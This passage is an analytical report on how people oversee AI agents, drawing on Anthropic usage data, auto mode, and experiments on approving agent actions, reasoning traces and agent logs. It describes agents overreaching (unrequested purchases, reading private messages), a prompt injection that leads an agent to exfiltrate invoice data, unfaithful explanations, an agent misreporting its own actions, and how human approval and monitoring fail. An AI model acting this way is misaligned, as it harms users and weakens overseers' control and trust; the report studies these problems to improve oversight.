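That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch the mistakes that matter, because nobody knows how many of the 91% of turns that weren't interrupted should have been. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

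Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. A firm that counts only the approvals it requires will miss these pauses. They are a weaker form of control than required approvals because they depend on the model recognising that it is unsure.

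### How often is a human involved?

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These are among the few large-scale figures on what agents do in practice, but a firm can't easily apply them to itself.

Anthropic had Claude make the judgements because privacy rules stopped the researchers from reading the data. When they checked some cases by hand, Claude's judgements that no human was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes misclassified cases without human involvement as having it. For example, a conversation might contain a person's message only because the agent was screening that message for abuse. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. However, the researchers could not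 see later checks in customers' own systems. If a retailer's agent sends its refund proposals to a separate screen for approval, the tool call may look unsupervised.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. This may be because complex tasks have more steps to approve, or because the people who assign them are experienced users who have stopped approving each step.

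Counting tool calls gives extra weight to agents that make many of them. If a programming agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and a refund agent makes four to settle a complaint, the programming agent accounts for 98% of the calls, even though each agent completed one task. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few percent.

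This particularly affects the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions. Anthropic's example of such an action is sending an email to a customer. An agent that edits code can read and change files all day without doing anything permanent. The refund agent makes four calls per complaint, including an email that is irreversible and a refund that is hard to get back, so that retailer's share would be between 25% and 50%, depending on how refunds are counted.

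The sample also includes tests. Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's financial trades really took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security exercises. All the traffic came from one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

### How many programmers have switched the prompts off?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures, based on the settings people choose. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. 62% of users had at some point either run a session that way or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can delete files, install programs or send data elsewhere.

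Many users also write standing rules that allow certain commands in advance. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that runs through Python". A program written in Python can delete the same files that a shell command can, so a user who meant to allow a few harmless scripts may have allowed nearly everything.

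The June figures don't show whether autonomy rose after February, because the earlier study measured how often people used full automatic approval and the later one measured how sessions began. But both studies show that a large minority of programming work goes ahead with no person approving each action. Users approved 97% of the remaining prompts, so even a session with prompts may involve less checking than it seems to.

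This suggests how a survey and a usage record could disagree without anyone lying. A manager might report that the company requires approval for every action because the product asks for it by default, while a quarter of the developers' sessions start with approval prompts turned off. The manager has no particular reason to find out unless the company manages the settings centrally or inspects them.

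Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In this mode, a separate AI model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise customers had been due to switch within about a month of the August announcement but had not yet been switched, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators first.

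Since August, programmers on these plans no longer approve actions by default and must choose to do so. The new default gives agents more autonomy because fewer actions wait for a person, though automated review still provides some control. Future surveys will have to account for this change, because a manager whose developers use auto mode could reasonably say either that the agents act without approval or that something reviews every risky action.

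Some firms had already made the choice for their employees. Garner Health, a health-care company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because frequent prompts were pushing engineers towards switching off the checks altogether. Anthropic picked these customers as success stories, so they may not be typical, but Gusto's reason fits the settings data well.

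### What do firms build for their staff and customers?

A programmer who watches an agent work can stop it at any time, but firms that build agents for other people usually decide in advance when a person will step in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studied such systems through 20 case studies and a survey of people who build agents. The survey received 306 responses, and the study concentrated on the 86 that described systems in real use or in pilots.

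Of these deployed agents, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so even with a random sample, the true figure for the 68% could easily be anywhere between 56% and 80%. The researchers instead recruited through a Berkeley summit, an online course, a meetup and their own networks, and their interviews leaned towards teams that had successfully deployed an agent.

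The number of steps is also a rough measure of autonomy. A refund agent can do a lot of damage in one step by paying out $5,000, while a research agent can read fifty documents without harming anyone. Pan and colleagues counted steps before *user* intervention, so a customer's reply to the refund agent after its fourth step might count even though no one at the retailer has checked the agent's work.

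In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the developers had set the order of the main tasks beforehand. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each task but can't change the sequence. In another case, the agent recommends a fix for a fault in a computer system and an engineer carries it out. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests before any change reached the real system.

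Many teams chose these limits because they didn't think agents were reliable enough without them. When Pan and colleagues asked builders for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, and 3% chose governance. Waiting for a person also did teams little harm, since two-thirds of the deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewees said agents that took minutes were still about ten times faster than people doing the same work.

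However, slow agents may be common partly because they are easy to supervise. If a retailer used an agent to settle complaints during phone calls, no one could check its work partway through without leaving the customer on hold.

### Are firms too cautious?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, firms are losing time to checks they don't need. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it earns more when agents do more work, but its evidence is still worth considering.

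Anthropic compared how long agents run with what they can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and an agent may finish the same task much faster. The success rate also matters, because few firms would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time.

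The trend in the longest turns is better evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, their length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. If users were getting longer runs from the same model, they had probably not been using everything it could do. But the measure covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, and it declined somewhat after mid-January. It also doesn't show how well the work turned out, so longer runs might mean that users had discovered unused ability or had begun to take more risks.

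Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions can therefore go together with better results, but the earlier interventions may still have been necessary. If the agent improved over those months, people would have had less to correct, so interventions would have fallen even if users had trusted it the right amount all along.

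The main reason for caution is that agents are less reliable over long tasks. If each step is right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, a ten-step task will succeed about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Someone who checks the work every ten steps can catch an error before the agent builds many more steps on it. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, so their reliability often falls less steeply, but a team might still set a limit of about ten steps for this reason, even for an agent that rarely errs.

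Errors are also harder to find outside programming. A developer can run the code and see whether it works. Pan and colleagues describe agents used in insurance whose mistakes are discovered only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Anthropic says checking an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may also take a lot of effort. In EY's survey, 55% of leaders named agents' reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to using them.

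Some of this caution may be unnecessary with newer models. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. By August 2026, Anthropic was promoting Claude Opus 5 for tasks that run for hours. A firm would still need to test looser limits on its own work, and some of the interviewed teams had found that a newer model could break an agent that had worked well.

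Programmers who switch off prompts know their agents well and certainly dislike the prompts, but their choice is weak evidence for the overhang. A developer who lets commands run without approval gets all the saved time, while the employer suffers most of the harm if the agent deletes a database. The developer may therefore accept more risk than the employer would.

On this evidence, Anthropic's claim is most convincing for programming in a separate copy of the code, where tests catch many errors and people can throw away bad work. It is much weaker for agents that pay money or write to customers. The retailer could test its own agent on several hundred old complaints that experienced staff have already settled, letting it decide them without help or real payments. If the agent makes no more costly mistakes alone than it does with a person approving each refund, the approvals are probably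 restricting it unnecessarily.

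## Does approving each action keep people in control?

Per-action approval gives a person the final say over everything an agent does, but people often approve actions they should have stopped. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands. In a smaller experiment, people without a software background stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond their requests. The two groups had very different prompts and jobs, and these differences are more useful to a firm than either figure alone.

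### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the larger experiment in August 2026 in support of auto mode, the automated review in Claude Code. A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

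The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed, so if either reviewer could have stopped a command, the total would have been 943, or 89.6%. That is discouraging for a firm that hopes people will catch what automated review misses, although people might do better if they saw only the doubtful cases.

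Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the late group may contain more people who click quickly. Either way, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired.

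The main objection is that the testers weren't working on their own code. A developer who lets an agent delete their employer's database could lose their job, but a tester who does so in a practice environment loses nothing and may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing there was worth protecting. Paid testers also have a reason to finish quickly. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual.

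Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either reviewer stopped in the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the catch rates alone can't show which reviewer a firm should prefer.

Anthropic also sells the alternative and decided what to publish. Its staff seem to believe the result, since they told Willison, a programmer and blogger, that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Yet Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones a business runs on. That advice may be consistent with the result, because reviewing three important changes a week is a different job from clicking through 50 prompts in a session. But the experiment didn't test how well people review occasional important changes.

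### What do approval rates show?

A high approval rate doesn't show on its own whether people are reviewing carefully. Anthropic suggests that the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts partly reflects people clicking by reflex, but careful people with a well-behaved agent would approve about as many. If 1% of commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

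Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. A plan describes the whole job before the agent starts, and a person sees far fewer plans than commands. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different approach. The 39% is therefore good evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, but weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

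Anthropic also has some evidence about harm in real work, which partly answers the objection about test environments. In May and June 2026, it used a model to grade how harmful the sessions flagged by its safety system were. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags harmless auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode will look safer than it is.

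### Would fewer prompts help?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. Its opening example compares a system that asks its reviewer about 5 actions a day with one that asks about 500. Every routine question uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous action, so the second system may be less safe than it sounds.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison of the two. Suppose one of the day's 500 actions is dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500 stops it about 5% of the time, going by the testers who had seen many prompts. A reviewer who sees only 5 stops it about 17% of the time when it is among them. The shorter list is therefore safer only if it includes the dangerous action more than 29% of the time (5 divided by 17). Five actions chosen at random would include it 1% of the time.

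*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports simulations that also show fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* is also based on modelling rather than a study of people, so a firm cannot use either paper to determine how many prompts its staff can handle.

Too many prompts can also lead people to abandon approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. If staff can switch the prompts off, a firm that requires approval for every command may therefore have less control than one that requires it for a few.

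### Supervising an assistant for a day

Most research on approval concerns programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and tidied up travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for those tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for or reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

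Yan compared three arrangements. Under per-action approval, 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Another 44 had automated review, in which a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to them. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

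People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions. Automated review blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Standing rules blocked the least, stopping 97 of 245 overreach actions (39.6%). After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

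The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules referred 199 overreach actions to participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved under automated review | Approved when a standing rule said "ask" |
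|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

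Choosing "ask" was understandable, since a rule against all spending would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for access to private information, while 10 chose "never", even though every attempt to access it that day was overreach. They were writing a rule for cases they hadn't seen yet, and "ask" looks like the cautious option.

It is harder to explain why people with standing rules then approved so much more than people without them. Those most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt. This can explain at most part of the difference, because even if everyone who saw no prompt would have refused, the group would have approved 54% of the overreach, against 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already protected themselves. Yan's data can't settle this, but they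 show that feeling in control is a poor guide to actual control, because participants reported high control under all three arrangements.

Approvals in this experiment weren't always mistakes, because the participant was the user, and a user who decides that $12 of travel insurance is good value has authorised it. Most people were happy for the assistant to ring the airport, and excluding that action, the per-action group blocked 68% of the overreach. An employee who approves a refund against the firm's policy is in a different position, because the money belongs to the firm.

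The automated arrangement also shows the limits of sending people only the important questions. The model referred all 7 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking every action it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 actions the user needed, including the airport ride.

### Why did one group stop 60% and the other 14%?

The number of prompts can't explain much of the gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so the fairest comparison is with Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, who still stopped only 17%.

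The two groups had different jobs. Yan told participants they would be supervising a new assistant and gave them no other task. Anthropic's testers had coding tasks to finish, and each prompt delayed them. Most employees who use agents are probably more like the testers, unless their firm employs people specifically to review what agents do.

The wording also differed. Anyone can judge "Read your private messages", but a shell command may be obscure even to a programmer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 31 reports in which the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. One such prompt was a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain any code.

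Harmful requests were also much more common in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's test. Overreach made up 7 of the 18 actions, so participants soon learned to expect it. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, after many harmless ones, which is closer to how real agents behave.

A third experiment helps separate these explanations. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

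Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
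| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

These groups differed only in the screen they saw, and the share of harmful requests that people stopped rose from 45% to 76%. Most of the gain came from simply giving people the facts. It is uncertain whether organising the facts better also helped. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points, but the results are also compatible with no effect. Each screen had only 20 users, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

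Even with the barest screen, people stopped 45% of harmful requests, about three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Hossain's volunteers, like Yan's, had no other work to do, and half of the requests they saw were harmful. None of the three experiments varied how rare the harmful actions were, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to rarity and how much to the demands of other work.

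Better screens also take longer to read. At these speeds, checking the retailer's 1,000 daily refunds would take about 4.5 hours with the most basic screen and more than 9 with the best one. The best screen probably makes sense for a few large refunds, but using it for all of them would recreate the staffing problem the retailer bought the agent to avoid.

### The checking that automation leaves to people

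The difficulty predates AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it among chemical plant operators and pilots of highly automated aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of other tasks and the job of watching the machine for rare faults.

People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone may likewise click "approve" without reading what they are approving, so an approval proves only that they were present.

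Operators also lose the knowledge they need. People who run a process by hand know its current state and practise their skills every day. If they only watch it, they lose that familiarity and practice, but still have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and there is little time to work out what. At the retailer, experienced staff can spot a bad refund today because they used to settle complaints themselves. After two years of approving the agent's proposals, they may be worse at it, and new staff will never have learned.

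Bainbridge also argues that monitoring can be an "impossible task". If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good basis for judging those decisions. This applies less to refunds, because the retailer bought its agent mainly for speed and an experienced employee can judge a kettle complaint well, though not at the agent's pace.

Her solution was an automatic alarm, which resembles today's automated review. But she also saw that somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and that an operator won't watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time.

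Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claiming that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires. A person has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, and the agent produces more material than anyone can read. So people rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Over time they also do less of the work that would keep their judgement sharp.

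Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, which Bainbridge's machines didn't pose. Developers often train AI models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training may produce agents whose output is even more confident and easier to skim, which would make reviewing harder still.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and some of its claims have more support than others. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue, but it happened within single sessions, so it can't show that people lose skills over months. Some of the evidence for lasting harm comes from studies of other activities, including one on brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed it.

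They also consider whether people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is meant to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They might sensibly adapt by giving up on single commands while still arguing over plans.

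### Where should the checkpoints go?

Instead of approving every action, users can let the agent complete several steps and then check them together. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried to calculate the best points to stop and check. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, most went back to the beginning, searched for the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step.

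In simplified form, the expected cost of leaving the agent alone until the next checkpoint is

time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to redo the work since)

Frequent checkpoints increase the first term and reduce the second. The time needed to explain a correction doesn't affect where to place checkpoints, because the person has to explain it whenever they find the error. The researchers' program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total. Unreliable steps get more checkpoints, while several reliable steps can share one.

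One of their tests uses a 12-step task in which each step succeeds 91% of the time and takes 10 seconds to redo. The agent will make at least one mistake about 68% of the time. If it makes a mistake at step 2 and nobody checks until the end, it has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it redoes only 3 steps, which takes 30 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 12, the earlier checkpoint adds time without reducing the rework.

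In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred having the checkpoints.

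Zhou and colleagues did not compare their schedule with per-action approval, so the time saved shows only that some checking along the way is better than none. Participants' expectations were also a worse guide than the model to where checks were needed. Many considered the shopping task trivial and expected few interruptions, but its steps were the least reliable of the three tasks, and the checkpoints saved the largest share of time on it. A firm that lets staff decide how closely to supervise an agent may get the least supervision on work that looks easy for a person.

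The model also assumes that people who check will notice an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left hidden defects. They often missed the defects but felt highly confident. Checking less often leaves more time for each check, but people can still miss errors.

More importantly for the retailer, the model minimises time and does not account for harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should include compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. For refunds, the sensible place for a checkpoint is just before the money is sent. If the retailer holds payments overnight, a reviewer can check the day's unusual refunds together.

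### Which approvals are worth keeping?

Approving a plan seems to be the most useful kind of approval for longer tasks, because people evidently engage with plans and early misunderstandings do the most harm if left uncorrected. A plan also lets a person object to the agent's aim rather than only to single actions. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several permission requests and watched the agent continue by another route, without knowing whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. However, an agent may not follow its plan, so approving the plan can't replace limits on what the agent is able to do.

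Asking a person to approve a single action still makes sense when the action is hard to reverse, such prompts are rare, and the screen shows what the reviewer needs to judge it. This view is based more on reasoning than on direct evidence. Participants in Hossain's and Yan's experiments did fairly well with a handful of clear prompts, but harmful requests were common in both. Neither experiment tested the situation a firm would most like to know about, in which an employee sees a few important requests a week and nearly all of them are fine.

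Asking people about things that only they know is also useful. An agent can't work out whether a customer service manager would rather replace a loyal customer's kettle or refund it. The person is then making a choice, so there may be no error for them to miss.

Approving routine commands is hard to defend as a safety measure, although it may help a newcomer learn what an agent does. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, a $1 check of one of the retailer's refunds would save about 22 cents. Managers writing rules also shouldn't assume that "ask" is the safe answer, because its safety depends on the person who later answers the question.

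The retailer can measure how good its reviewers are by repeating Anthropic's method. It would add invented wrong refunds to the queue and make sure that the payment system never pays them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. If the retailer plants 50 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 20, their true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. That is below the 62.5% needed for checking every refund to pay for itself, so the retailer should check fewer refunds or give its reviewers a better screen.

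Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The retailer can avoid most of that problem by telling reviewers that the queue contains tests and keeping the invented refunds out of the agent's record. It should also be careful about using the results to judge individual employees, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a form of workplace surveillance. A reviewer who fears punishment for missing a planted error may refuse anything doubtful, and honest customers would then wait longer for their money.

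## Does seeing more of an agent's work lead people to trust it rightly?

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw more facts about a request stopped more of the harmful ones. Developers often make the broader claim that transparency builds trust. A firm also needs its trust to match how reliable the agent is. People who see more of an AI's work often accept more of it or feel surer of their judgement, but they don't get much better at telling good work from bad.

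Suppose the refund agent proposes 100 refunds, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer approves 60 of the 80 right ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The agent then starts adding a well-written note to each proposal, and the reviewer approves 72 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Approvals have risen from 75 to 90, so trust has gone up. But the reviewer still approves the same share of wrong refunds as of right ones, and the retailer pays three more wrong ones. To find out whether the notes help, the retailer has to count approvals of right and wrong refunds separately.

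### What do people look at?

Programmers judge agents mainly by what they can observe. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes by hand, 67.0% checked its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check its work. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. This is sensible because a programmer can inspect a changed file without relying on the agent's description of it.

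They are much less sure about what they can't see, such as which files an agent reads or where their data goes. One interviewee, whose agents hand parts of a job to other agents, said "you can't really perceive" what those other agents are doing. Only 27.1% of respondents called agents transparent, and most of the others chose "partially or conditionally".

While 57.9% of respondents wanted permanent records or audit logs, 42.1% sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read. A log that nobody reads on an ordinary day can still be valuable after something goes wrong, but a firm shouldn't assume that anyone is checking an agent just because a log exists.

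Some people trust agents without seeing much of their work. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." Others relied on a controlled environment or their employer's safeguards. The study does not establish how often such trust is well placed.

### Why might a stated reason not be the real one?

A language model produces its output through calculations that people can't read directly. Many current models also write intermediate text before they answer, called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought". The trace can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input when writing the rest. But it isn't a record of the calculations, and it may leave out something that affected the answer.

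*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites studies in which models reached correct answers through reasoning traces that made no sense to a reader. It also notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace. An explanation written after the answer is even further from the process that produced the answer, because the model is then justifying a decision it has already made. It can often write a plausible justification even when the decision is wrong.

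Suppose the refund agent refuses an angry customer's claim, citing the 30-day limit in its note. The customer bought the kettle 32 days ago, so the note is true, but the agent might have allowed the same claim from a polite customer. The retailer can test this by submitting angry and polite versions of the complaint several times each, since a model's decisions also vary by chance. If the polite version succeeds much more often, the note is missing part of the reason.

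Traces are still useful for monitoring because an agent may write down a plan to do something forbidden before acting on it. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that auditors also need other methods.

### Do explanations help people recognise wrong answers?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people used a statistical model to estimate apartment prices. Some saw how the model calculated its predictions, and others saw only the predictions. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because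 they had too much information to take in. The explanation they saw was completely accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model. They showed high-school graduates hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw a different kind of explanation.

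| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this more strongly for one-sided arguments than for traces. People who saw a full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they made as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides.

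Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about 7 percentage points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. A retailer could reasonably try two-sided notes without assuming that they will work. Such a note might say that the kettle is inside the extended returns period but that the customer's photo shows a dent.

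More worryingly, participants seem to have treated a clear explanation as a sign of a correct answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written those arguments independently of the first model's reasoning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

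Explanations may also matter less to people who know the subject. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation. Those who thought they might solve it with more time judged correctly 47.4% of the time without an explanation and 64.0% of the time with arguments on both sides. These subgroups were small, but the result suggests that an experienced refund reviewer might do well to decide before reading the agent's note.

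### What happens when people check an agent's log?

Participants in that experiment could do little to check the answers themselves, but a refund reviewer can open the order and see whether the agent read it correctly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The employees used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, its steps and screenshots of the pages it visits.

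In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common mistake, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to an online shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error.

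A firm can catch some of these errors by checking an agent's claims automatically. *ReUseIt* (2025) proposes comparing the claims with screenshots, system logs and changes to the web page. It also found in a user study that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its own behaviour. At the retailer, software could check every note that reports a refund against the payment system, which would be cheaper and more reliable than asking a person to do it.

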